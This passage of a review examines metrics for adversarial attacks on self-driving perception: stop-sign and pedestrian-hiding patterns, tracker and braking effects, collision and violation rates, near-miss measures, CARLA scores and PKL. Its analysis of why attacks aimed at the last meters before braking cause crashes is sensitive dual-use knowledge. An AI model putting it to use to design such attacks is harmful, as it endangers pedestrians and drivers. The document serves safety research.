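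The simulated car approached a stop sign on a straight city road at 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 mph. The team also varied the lighting (sunrise, noon or sunset) and the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), although the results table shows these variations only at 25 mph. Each result is an average of ten runs. At the component level, the team measured the share of missed frames and a version of Zhao and colleagues' "best 100 frames" score, shortened to 50 frames because most runs ended within 100.

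ShapeShifter produced the most striking results. These are from sunny runs at noon:

| Speed | Sign missed within 10 m | Sign missed within 30 m | Best 50 frames | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91.3% | 67.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 mph | 99.8% | 60.4% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 20 mph | 100% | 68.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 100% | 69.2% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 71.2% | 98.0% | 0% |

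The attack worked only at 10 mph, where its score within 10 meters was lowest. The driving outcome may have affected that score, because a car that ignores the sign drives past it, while a car that stops records its last frames from the stop line. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of the stack, which differed in how they used a map and how they estimated the distance to the sign. In one version, the car always stopped when driving at 10 mph, and the attack scored 100% within 10 meters at that speed.

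Neither RP2 nor the attack by Zhao and colleagues ever made the car cross the line. Shen and colleagues describe all three attacks as very effective at the component level, but their table fully supports this only for ShapeShifter. RP2 scored 100% on the best-50-frames measure at 10 mph but only 55% at 25 mph, and Zhao and colleagues' attack fell to 47% at 15 mph. For these two attacks, the gap between component-level and system-level results is smaller than the paper's summary suggests.

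Shen and colleagues attribute the lack of violations mainly to tracking. Their tracker kept a sign for 40 missed frames, or two seconds, and the car began braking at 3.4 m/s² once a tracked sign came within its braking distance. To delete an existing track before that point, an attack has to hide the sign for two full seconds beforehand. The required distance grows quickly with speed:

| Speed | Distance covered in two seconds | Braking distance | Sign must stay hidden from |
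|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 9 m | 3 m | 12 m |
| 15 mph | 13 m | 7 m | 20 m |
| 20 mph | 18 m | 12 m | 30 m |
| 25 mph | 22 m | 18 m | 41 m |
| 30 mph | 27 m | 26 m | 53 m |

ShapeShifter hid the stop sign reliably in the last 10 meters but much less reliably farther out. That range was roughly enough for the attack to succeed at 10 mph but far too short at 30 mph.

The best-50-frames score fails here for a different reason. A score of 100% means 50 misses in a row, which is more than enough to delete a track, yet the car stopped in most of the settings with that score. The long runs of misses must have come when they could not keep the car from stopping, for example before the tracker had first registered the sign or when the car had almost stopped.

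### Detection rates from a real road

*On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 conference poster by Wang, Luo and colleagues, reported early tests in which RP2 and FTE had no effect on a car at common speeds for roads with stop signs. The full study by Wang and colleagues a year later covered five combinations of attack and detector. The team measured detection rates in video filmed on a real road, then made a simulated car's detector miss the sign as often as the real one had at each distance. The rest of the stack was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from openpilot. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting from different starting positions.

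The attacks' overall success rates against the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but none made the car cross the stop line. The attacks were too weak just before the braking point to keep the tracker from registering the sign.

The 5.2% comes from testing Zhao and colleagues' pattern on Faster R-CNN, which still detected the stop sign in every frame up to 40 meters away. Wang and colleagues suspect that their copy of the detector differed from the one the pattern was designed for. This combination adds little to the finding because the attack barely affected the detector, leaving few missed detections for the rest of the stack to compensate for.

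The finding also covers fewer speeds than it seems to. The main results table gives a violation rate of 0% at all three speeds for both attacked and ordinary signs. Wang and colleagues left RP2 at 30 and 35 mph and FTE on YOLOv3 at 35 mph out of a later table because they included only settings in which the car never ran an ordinary sign.

With YOLOv2, the car apparently ran ordinary stop signs at 30 mph. That is plausible, since the car needed 15 meters to stop and YOLOv2 detected an ordinary sign in only 31% of frames between 15 and 20 meters, and in none beyond 20 meters. If the same exclusion applies to the other attack on YOLOv3, the finding of no violations is based on 11 of the 15 settings, or 110 runs.

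### Attacks aimed at the critical range

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to work within the system-critical range. Across the six settings with a clean baseline, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70%. The overall ASR rose much less, from an average of 55% to 74%. Within the critical range it rose from 31% to 69%. (The paper describes these increases as 33% and 122%, which are relative changes, not percentage points.)

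A rough calculation explains most of the individual results. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames per second and the tracker registers a sign only after it is detected in four consecutive frames. In the last 5 meters before the braking point, the car records about nine frames at 25 mph, seven at 30 mph and six at 35 mph. Four consecutive detections within those frames are enough for the car to register the sign in time.

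The earlier formula for a run of misses works equally well for a run of detections. Against the redesigned FTE attack at 30 mph, YOLOv5 found the sign in 52.8% of frames between 15 and 20 meters. The chance of four detections in a row is:

0.528⁴ × [1 + (7 − 4) × (1 − 0.528)] ≈ 0.19

The car should therefore miss its chance to stop in about 81% of runs. It crossed the line in 80%. The other settings also match fairly well (the values for 25 mph include a small correction, because nine frames leave room for two separate runs):

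| Redesigned attack | Speed | Detection rate just before the braking point | Expected violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 65% | 51% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 53% | 81% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 7% | 100% | 100% |

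Wang and colleagues readjusted the attack on YOLOv5 for 25 mph and got one violation in ten runs, a result they use in their average.

The match is partly expected because the simulation, like the formula, treats missed detections as independent within each distance range. The calculation also overstates the danger of the original attacks. It predicts that the original RP2 sign attack would succeed in about a quarter of runs at 25 mph, but it succeeded in none of the ten runs. The calculation still shows why a few meters of road can matter more than the rest of the approach.

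Even an average over the critical range can hide differences within a few meters. At 25 mph, the redesigned RP2 patch averaged only 55% within the range but caused violations in nine out of ten runs. The redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv3 averaged 66% but caused violations in only 40% of runs. Under the FTE attack, the detector saw the sign more often between 10 and 15 meters, just before the car had to brake.

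### Testing the "no effect" finding

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that none of the representative earlier attacks can achieve any system-level effects, but the results of their own later tests are more mixed.

The main tests assumed hard braking at 6.0 m/s². In a separate test at 35 mph, the team tried the FTE attack on YOLOv5 with two braking rates and three tracker settings (H detections in a row create a track, and R misses in a row delete it):

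| Tracker settings | Original, 6.0 m/s² | Original, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned, 6.0 m/s² | Redesigned, 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (H = 3, R = 5) | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Research tracker (H = 4, R = 40) | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

With gentler braking, violations occurred in 11 of 30 runs with the original attack. The test has no baseline for an ordinary sign, but the attack probably caused some of these violations, because YOLOv5 detected an ordinary sign in 89% of frames between 25 and 30 meters and the FTE sign in only 48%. The original attack's violation rate averaged 18% over all six settings.

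The pedestrian tests contradict a general claim of "no effect" more strongly. Wang and colleagues used an earlier pattern, designed for a T-shirt, that hides its wearer from the detector. They added the pattern digitally to real video, measured the detection rates and ran the simulated car ten times per setting. The table shows how often the car hit the pedestrian, first with the original pattern and then with the redesigned one:

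| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

The average collision rate was 47% for the original pattern and 82% for the redesigned one. At 35 mph, the original pattern's average was 80%, so most runs at that speed ended in a crash even though nobody had designed the pattern with the driving stack in mind.

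Wang and colleagues report no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the attack caused. The missing baseline matters most for YOLOv2, which had a collision rate of 100% at 30 and 35 mph, the same speeds at which the car had apparently run ordinary stop signs. Without YOLOv2, the original pattern's average falls to 33%, and even that is an upper limit on the pattern's effect. There were no collisions at 25 mph, though, which suggests that YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 could usually find a pedestrian in time at that speed.

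Stop-sign results also differ on other driving stacks. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test of several published patterns, including those of Chen and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues, on a car with automatic braking in the CARLA simulator. The car stopped correctly for an ordinary sign but braked late and drove past the altered ones. The paper gives no violation rate to compare with the earlier studies.

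Some older attacks had a clear effect on a full driving stack from the start. Wang's (2024) dissertation, *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, which also includes the stop-sign study, describes a traffic cone shaped so that neither the camera nor the LiDAR detects it. In simulation, a car running Apollo crashed in all 100 runs with that cone and in none with an ordinary one.

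The "no effect" finding is therefore best limited to the stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, at 25 to 35 mph, with hard braking and a detector good enough for the car to stop at an ordinary sign.

### Equal scores, different outcomes

Against YOLOv3, the original FTE stop sign and the original T-shirt pattern had similar ASRs but led to different driving outcomes at 30 mph. The sign's overall ASR was 53.3%, and averaging the published rates for the T-shirt in the same way gives 53.6%. At that speed, the car stopped for the sign in all ten runs but hit the pedestrian in five out of ten.

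Under the two attacks, YOLOv3 missed the stop sign in 13% of frames and the pedestrian in 32% between 15 and 20 meters, just before the car had to brake. The same calculation as before gives an expected collision rate of about 58% for the pedestrian, close to the observed 50%.

A small change in overall ASR can also accompany a large change in the collision rate. Redesigning the T-shirt pattern raised its overall ASR against YOLOv5 from 53% to 56%, while the collision rate, averaged over the three speeds, rose from 23% to 80%. Most researchers would treat the two patterns as equally effective if they saw only the ASR.

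Speed can change the outcome even when the attack, the detector and the detection rates stay the same. The redesigned FTE sign never made the car with YOLOv5 cross the line at 25 mph, but did so in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in every run at 35 mph. ShapeShifter worked only at the lowest speed. Higher speeds lengthen the braking distance, which helps an attack that works far from the sign, but they also give an attack that works near the sign less time to keep it undetected until the tracker drops it.

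Braking had a clear effect too, since the original FTE sign was followed by violations only when the car braked gently.

Shen and colleagues' results make sense only if the tracker preserved the sign through many missed frames, but the parameter test by Wang and colleagues does not establish how much the tracker's settings matter. The violation rates with gentle braking were 20%, 40% and 50%, or two, four and five runs out of ten, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. Autoware's setting had the highest rate even though it needs the fewest detections to register a sign. Measuring the tracker's effect would take many more runs per setting, ideally with an attack that succeeds about half the time.

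## Collisions, violations, near-misses and failed trips as metrics

The stop-sign and pedestrian experiments counted the runs in which the car crossed a line or hit someone. These counts are much closer to the harm itself than a detector's miss rate is, but they can mislead, depending on which runs researchers include and how they define an event.

### Collisions and broken traffic rules

The collision rate is the share of runs in which the car touches another road user or an object. It suits attacks that hide pedestrians, vehicles or obstacles from the car's perception system, because the danger is that the car drives into them.

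The collision rate counts all crashes equally, regardless of impact speed. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 50 km/h involves about 14 times as much energy as one at 13.5 km/h. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* argues more broadly that existing metrics generally cannot compare the severity of different failures. Researchers should report the speed of every impact along with the rate, since a simulator can record it with almost no extra work.

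The violation rate is the share of runs in which the car breaks a stated traffic rule. The rule has to be precise. A car that stops two meters past the stop line counts as both a stop and a violation, so a "stopping rate" and a violation rate can add up to more than 100%.

The violation distance, or how far the car goes past the line, separates a slight overshoot from a drive through the junction. However, it exists only for runs with a violation, so its average can fall even when an attack makes the car's driving worse. Suppose a car overshoots the line at an ordinary sign in one run out of ten, by 8 meters, and at an altered sign in nine runs out of ten, by 2 meters on average. The altered sign is worse, yet the average violation distance falls from 8 meters to 2. Counting runs without a violation as zero gives averages of 0.8 meters for the ordinary sign and 1.8 for the altered one, so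 the altered sign correctly scores worse.

Lane departure can mean the share of runs in which the car leaves its lane or its average distance from the lane's center. The average distance is a poor measure of danger. In the closed-loop tests of *AD²*, the end-to-end network Transfuser drove a 1,130-meter route in the CARLA simulator and stayed 0.23 meters from the center on average. When an attack blurred every fourth camera frame, the average fell to 0.13 meters. But the car's penalty score for that run matches only one combination of infractions, collisions with two vehicles and a pedestrian.

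### Attacks that stop the car

An appearing attack, which makes a car detect a false obstacle, may cause no collisions. The car will usually brake, arrive late or fail to arrive instead. If no vehicle follows it in the test scenario, even an emergency stop on a fast road leaves the collision rate at zero, so these attacks need other metrics.

Unnecessary braking is braking that nothing on the road requires. To measure it, researchers need a threshold for how much slowing counts and a check that the car does not brake at the same place without the attack. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a 2026 study of cars that share sensor data, tested its attack on 12 roads that the car drove cleanly without it. Under attack, the car braked on nine of them, so that braking was unnecessary.

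The car lost an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s². That is close to the gentle braking rate that highway engineers use, so the typical case was a firm slowdown, not an emergency stop. From at least 22 km/h, the car slowed to 18 km/h in one successful case and to 6.5 km/h in the worst. The success count of nine out of 12 weights both cases equally, although the second would be far more dangerous with another car close behind.

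Trip delay is how much longer the car takes to complete a route with the attack than without it. A trip failure is a run in which the car doesn't complete its route in the allowed time. Time limits vary between benchmarks. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public driving benchmark, a run ends if the car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. By that rule, a car that waits 170 seconds for a false obstacle and then drives on has a trip delay but not a trip failure. The rules also penalize a car that drives too slowly compared with nearby traffic.

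A run that never finishes has no travel time, so the average delay leaves out the worst runs. If eight out of ten runs finish an average of 10 seconds late and the other two never finish, the reported average delay is 10 seconds. A stronger attack that also keeps the slowest of those eight from finishing could reduce the average. Researchers should report the share of failed trips along with the delay.

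Some benchmarks combine safety and completion in a success rate. In Bench2Drive, as *SafeDrive* (2026) describes it, a route counts as successful only if the car reaches its destination in time and without any infractions. A crash and a stranded car both lower this rate, but it doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't reflect how severe the failure was, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out.

### Runs missing from the collision rate

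A collision rate can fall because an attack keeps the car from driving at all. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) give the clearest example in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*. They attacked two detectors that locate objects in 3D using a pair of cameras, and passed the results to a path planner. They tested each setting on 600 recorded street and highway scenes. In each scene, the planner had to find a path to a point 15 meters ahead, in the same lane or an adjacent one.

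In some scenes, the planner found no path. Zhang and colleagues therefore used three rates:

success rate = scenes with a path ÷ all scenes

collision rate = scenes with a collision ÷ scenes with a path

safe driving rate = scenes with a collision-free path ÷ all scenes

The next table shows why the third is necessary. It gives their results for a detector called Stereo R-CNN and a change to the left lane, with and without an adversarial patch at a random position in the image:

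| Metric | No attack | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Collision rate | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Safe driving rate | 87.0% | 68.9% |

The patch reduced the number of scenes with a collision from about 17 to 8, but increased the number in which the planner had no path from about 61 to 178. It made the detector report false objects, which often blocked every path. The collision rate alone would therefore suggest that the patch made driving safer.

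Dividing the number of collisions by all 600 scenes would not have solved the problem, because that rate also falls, from about 2.8% to 1.3%. The collision rate should be reported together with how often the car had no path to drive.

The safe driving rate has the opposite weakness because it counts every planning failure as unsafe. A real car without a path might stop harmlessly, or it might stop in fast traffic. When the patch was in the part of the image that the car was driving toward, the safe driving rate for staying in the lane fell from 95.3% to 54.7%. Collisions rose only from about 1% to 3% of all scenes, and planning failures accounted for almost all of the remaining drop. It would be clearer to report collisions and planning failures separately, each as a share of all scenes.

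### Detector precision and driving safety

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that an attack's effect on detector precision is "decoupled" from its effect on driving safety. They compared two kinds of attack, patches and faint noise over the whole image. The table shows average precision for the easiest objects and the safe driving rate for staying in the lane. DSGN is one of the two detectors they tested.

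| Attack | Average precision | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, DSGN | 70.9% → 22.0% | 95.8% → 96.0% |
| Patch at a random position, Stereo R-CNN | 56.5% → 53.2% | 95.3% → 80.1% |
| Patch in the direction of travel, Stereo R-CNN | 56.5% → 47.8% | 95.3% → 54.7% |

The noise damaged precision the most but had no visible effect on driving. Stronger noise reduced DSGN's precision almost to zero, but even at the strongest setting, the safe driving rate fell by at most 3.3 percentage points in any of the three lanes.

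The location of the false objects explains this result. Nearly all of the many false objects produced by the noise were beside the road, away from the car's planned path. The patch produced only a few, but some were on the road and blocked the car. Zhang and colleagues suspected that false objects form more easily on the complicated textures beside a road than on plain asphalt. When they replaced the roadside texture with road surface in example scenes, the false objects there disappeared.

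This early attempt to connect the two levels used a limited test. Each scene was a single moment from a recorded drive, so later images could neither correct the error nor make it worse. With perfect detections, the planner found a safe path in 98.0% of the scenes in which the car stayed in its lane, but the paper gives no figure for a planner that receives no detections. If most of the scenes had 15 meters of clear road ahead, such a planner would have scored well too. The noise may have had little effect partly because the scenes were easy.

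For changes to the right lane, noise that brought DSGN's precision close to zero also raised its collision rate from 1.7% to 3.6%, or from about 9 scenes to 18. The paper describes this as barely a change. The results show that the loss of precision is a poor guide to the loss of safety, but calling the two "decoupled" understates the noise's effect on driving.

### Near-misses

A near-miss is a run without contact in which a safety margin falls below a set threshold. The simplest margin is the minimum distance, the smallest gap between the car and another road user during the run. Because this measure ignores speed and direction, it can flag cars in neighboring lanes, which regularly pass within 2 meters of each other, and miss a 15-meter gap that is far too small at highway speed.

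Minimum distance can also narrow the range of crashes a test finds. Many programs that search for dangerous scenarios favor those where two vehicles come close. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Conflicts to Collisions* that one such program, tested on Apollo, kept finding the same kind of crash. Their own program first looked for "conflicts", where two vehicles reach the same place at nearly the same time, and then adjusted the other vehicles until a collision occurred. On straight roads, it found up to 12 types of collision, while the older program found 6.

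Time-to-collision (TTC) takes speed into account:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 meters behind a stopped truck and approaching at 10 m/s has a time-to-collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. TTC assumes that both road users keep their current motion, so it is undefined when the gap is not shrinking. A car following one meter behind another at the same speed therefore has no TTC, even though any braking by the car in front could cause a crash.

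Situations with the same TTC can also require very different braking. A car approaching a stopped truck at 5 m/s from 10 meters away has a TTC of 2 seconds, as does one approaching at 20 m/s from 40 meters. The first must brake at 1.25 m/s² to avoid a crash, and the second at 5 m/s². For paths that cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time instead. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines it as the time between the first road user leaving the crossing zone and the second arriving.

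*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* also used TTC to measure late braking. TTC fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5 in 4 of the 10 tests with a stopped vehicle. In the worst case, the car was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, or about 60 centimeters of road. Two cases in the appendix ended in collisions, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h. The paper gives no overall collision rate, but late braking shows a loss of safety even in runs without a collision.

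The number of near-misses depends on the time-to-collision (TTC) threshold. In a run that the study lists as a failed attack, the car recognized the obstacle again and stopped, with a minimum TTC of 1.86 seconds. This run counts as a near-miss with a threshold of 2 seconds but not with one of 1.5 seconds. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold in advance and publishing the minimum TTC of every run.

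The same study shows that a large error inside the driving stack can be harmless. On recorded drives, it measured how far the predicted path of a nearby vehicle was from the true path on average, and how close the predicted path came to the victim. It counted a predicted distance below 3 meters as dangerous, on the grounds that this would trigger emergency braking. Four of its examples are:

| Situation | Average prediction error | Closest predicted distance |
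|---|---|---|
| Attacking car turning in from a side road | 0.96 m | 2.95 m |
| Vehicle turning at an intersection | 1.70 m | 0.87 m |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 2.40 m | 2.16 m |
| Distant vehicle on a curve | 6.64 m | 8.08 m |

The largest error did no harm because the false path curved away from the victim, but an error of less than a meter crossed the danger threshold when it pointed toward the car.

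These distances are still predictions, not outcomes. The abstract reports unsafe behavior, such as needless hard braking, in up to 50% of scenarios, but that figure comes from the 3-meter test on recorded drives, where no car could respond to the attack. The closed-loop tests on 12 roads and in 10 obstacle cases are better evidence about driving, though their samples are much smaller.

### Whether near-misses predict crashes

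Road-safety researchers have studied near-misses for decades because crashes are too rare to be a practical measure of a road's safety. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* describes the usual pyramid model, with ordinary encounters at the bottom, near-misses above them and fatal crashes at the top. If each level were a fixed fraction of the one below, researchers could estimate the number of crashes by counting near-misses.

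The evidence does not support a fixed ratio of accidents to near-misses. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), researchers usually test a near-miss measure by checking whether it correlates with the number of accidents, but the ratio between the two is hard to keep stable. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) reports that some researchers think a near-miss becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action, while others regard near-misses and crashes as separate kinds of events.

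A newer approach uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, extreme observations. Researchers take the lowest TTC from each of many encounters, fit a curve to the smallest of these values and extend it to zero, the point of contact. This gives an estimated crash probability, which a count of near-misses alone cannot provide, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains. According to that review, Anis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to data from self-driving cars on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

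None of this research establishes how dangerous a near-miss is under attack. In ordinary traffic, a near-miss often ends safely because someone notices the danger and brakes or swerves. A hiding attack interferes with that reaction, so a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds could be more dangerous under attack than in normal driving. Estimating collision risk by extrapolating near-miss data to a time-to-collision of zero also requires far more encounters than the ten or so runs in a typical attack study.

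A near-miss is therefore good evidence that an attack has reduced the safety margin, if researchers also measure the margin in the same scenario without the attack. The fall from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5 is informative because it includes that baseline, but researchers should not convert it into a crash rate.

### The CARLA driving score

Tests in the CARLA simulator often combine several outcomes in a driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completed by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign scores:

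90 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 43.2

This formula can reward a car for giving up. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when that happens. Suppose a car's infractions multiply its score by a factor I for each kilometer, on average. After it has completed a fraction x of a route that is L kilometers long, its expected score is about:

100 × x × I^(L × x)

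For Zimmerlin and colleagues' driving network, penalties multiplied the score by about 0.43 for each kilometer driven. The routes averaged 10.3 kilometers, but the expected score peaks after only 1.2 kilometers, because the penalties for driving farther outweigh the gain in distance. When the researchers made the car stop after 1.5 kilometers, it completed 11% of the route instead of 69%, and its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10.

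If a car already drives badly on a long route, an appearing attack that leaves it stuck early on could raise its driving score.

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because participants had learned to stop early. The new version adds up the infractions, with a weight of 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. It then divides the percentage completed by one plus this sum. The same run now scores:

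90 ÷ (1 + 0.7 + 0.25) ≈ 46.2

Under this formula, a car that commits infractions at a steady rate always raises its score by driving farther. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. *AD²*, published in 2026, still used the old factors.

Any such formula also reflects judgments about which harms matter most. Under the old formula, a car that completed the route but ran two red lights scored 49, while one that hit a pedestrian scored 50. The new one gives the first car 56 and the second 50, but four missed stop signs still lower the score as much as hitting a pedestrian. A collision can lower the score twice under either formula. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that collisions often block the route or cause a timeout, which also reduces route completion. Neither formula includes impact speed, and a run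 with a TTC of 0.1 seconds but no contact can still score 100.

The results of *AD²* show how much a single score can conceal. The study tested Transfuser and a second network, Interfuser, under several camera attacks:

| Test | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, every frame blurred | 0.13 | 64.8% | 0.002 |
| Transfuser, strong electromagnetic interference | 0.26 | 0.26% | 1.0 |
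| Interfuser, no attack | 74.2 | 74.2% | 1.0 |
| Interfuser, every 11th frame blurred | 70.0 | 100% | 0.7 |

The first two scores are almost the same, but the first car committed at least nine infractions, while the second got stuck after about 3 meters without committing any. The study's headline result, a drop of up to 99% in the driving score, could describe either one. The other two rows also have similar scores. Interfuser drove so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time, but under the blur attack it finished the route and ran a red light.

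Interfuser got a perfect driving score of 100 in three of the nine interference tests, 26 points more than without an attack. The unattacked score was low because of a timeout, and each score seems to come from a single run, so the difference doesn't mean that interference improves driving. Researchers who report a driving score should also list the route completion and every type of infraction, with and without the attack.

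### How many runs are enough

Many attack studies use ten runs per setting. If none of them ends in a crash or violation, the attack may still be dangerous. When the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

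p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an event | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A car that ran one stop sign in four would be dangerous, yet it would pass a ten-run test without a violation about 6% of the time. The evidence that the original stop-sign attacks caused no violations is stronger than in any one setting, because it covers at least 110 runs. Pooling those runs lowers the upper bound on the violation rate to about 3%, but only for the average over the speeds and detectors tested, and the rate in one setting could still be much higher.

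Positive results are just as uncertain. Needless braking on 9 of 12 roads is compatible with a true rate between 43% and 95%, and late braking in 4 of 10 cases with a true rate between 12% and 74% (two-sided 95% intervals). The study therefore shows that both attacks can work but gives only a rough idea of how often.

The benign baseline has the same uncertainty. If a car crashes in four of ten runs under attack and in none of ten without it, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. Five crashes against none would bring it below that limit. Detecting a difference takes more runs when the baseline isn't zero, so testing the ordinary sign or scene only once or twice is not enough.

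All these calculations assume independent runs. If a simulator repeats the same drive ten times, the ten results count as only one observation. Varying the starting position, traffic and weather helps, although the resulting rate applies only to that mix of conditions.

Repeating the same test can give different results. Zimmerlin and colleagues submitted the same driving network to CARLA's benchmark repeatedly and got scores that differed by more than one point, on a test where their best score was 5.6. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the attacker's search found roads where an attack worked, but the vehicle did not always brake when the researchers ran the test again. Several runs on each road would show whether the attack works reliably on some roads or only occasionally on all of them.

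## Offline scores meant to predict driving outcomes

Counting crashes takes many slow simulator runs. A faster approach is to score the software on recorded drives, giving more weight to errors that would change how the car moves. Such a score is open-loop because the recording stays the same whatever the software outputs. Its usefulness depends on how well it predicts what happens when the software controls the car.

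### Measuring the change in the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed such a score in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They run a planner twice on the same recorded moment, once with the true objects and once with the detected objects, and measure how much the output changes. The change is large for a false car directly ahead and almost zero for a missed car in a distant parking lot.

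The planner is a neural network trained on recorded vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Its inputs are a map and the objects from the last two seconds. It divides the area around the car into cells 0.3 meters wide and estimates the probability that the car will be in each cell at every quarter-second over the next four seconds.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P:

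D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all cells x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, adds this up over the 16 time steps:

PKL = sum over Δ of D( p(position at t + Δ | true objects) ‖ p(position at t + Δ | detected objects) )

A perfect detector gets a PKL of 0, and larger values are worse. A simple example has one time step and two cells. Given the true objects, the planner gives a 90% chance that the car has stopped behind a truck and a 10% chance that it has driven on. If the detector misses the truck and the probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car and the chance of stopping falls only from 90% to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002. Average precision would count each error as one missed vehicle.

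The main evidence for PKL is a survey. Philion and colleagues picked 75 scenes in which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes detection score, a hand-designed score that combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Online workers then judged which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, and 79% of their 730 answers agreed with PKL. Some workers' comments suggest that they misunderstood the task. Even a perfect survey would only show that PKL matches people's intuitions about danger, since no car drove with these detectors.

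*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with mean average precision (mAP) for three detectors and found that the two metrics agreed overall but differed in some conditions, such as heavy traffic, intersections and rain. PKL was 6 to 10 times as high when the car was moving slowly as when it was standing still, although mAP barely changed. A stationary car's plan is hard to disturb, so a dataset with many red lights will make a detector look better on PKL.

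PKL has some weaknesses as a safety measure:

- **It measures how much the plan changes, not whether the new plan is worse.** Braking early for a real pedestrian and swerving toward one could both produce a large value.
- **The planner does not know the route.** At an intersection it cannot tell whether the car is supposed to turn, so its predictions are vague where many accidents happen.
- **Other road users do not react during the four seconds.** Philion and colleagues consider this reasonable over such a short time.
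- **The result is usually an average.** *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes taking the mean and median over all samples. A median can hide a rare but deadly error completely.

PKL can also miss a serious error. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a competing metric based on the planner's costs, gives an example in which a perception error made the braking far more abrupt, raising the jerk (rate of change of acceleration) from 0.72 to 76.4 m/s³. PKL did not flag the error. This is a single example from a paper proposing a rival metric, and it does not show how often PKL misses such errors.

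Researchers could score an attack by computing PKL on the same recording with and without the attack. This would suit attacks that hide vehicles or pedestrians. It would not work for the stop-sign attacks, at least with the published planner, because that planner does not take traffic signs as input.

### Lane detection scored by drift

The link between perception and driving is more direct in lane keeping, where the software finds the lane lines and steers toward the middle. Researchers have usually scored lane detectors by accuracy, the share of points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of their true position. Sato and Chen (2022) object in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* that the 20-pixel limit is arbitrary and that accuracy gives distant points as much weight as near ones. Accuracy also gives the lines of neighboring lanes the same weight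 as those of the car's own lane, although the car steers by its own.

They propose two replacements. The first, end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD), is the car's largest distance from the lane center during a short closed-loop drive:

E2E-LD = maximum over t of |L(t) − C(t)|

L(t) is the car's sideways position at time t and C(t) is the lane center. This is a driving outcome, but it requires a new image after every steering decision. The second, per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD), needs only one image:

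1. The detector finds the lane lines in the image, and the steering software responds.
2. For the remaining steps, the simulated car follows the true lane center, with no further images.
3. PSLD is the largest distance from the center, divided by the number of steps.

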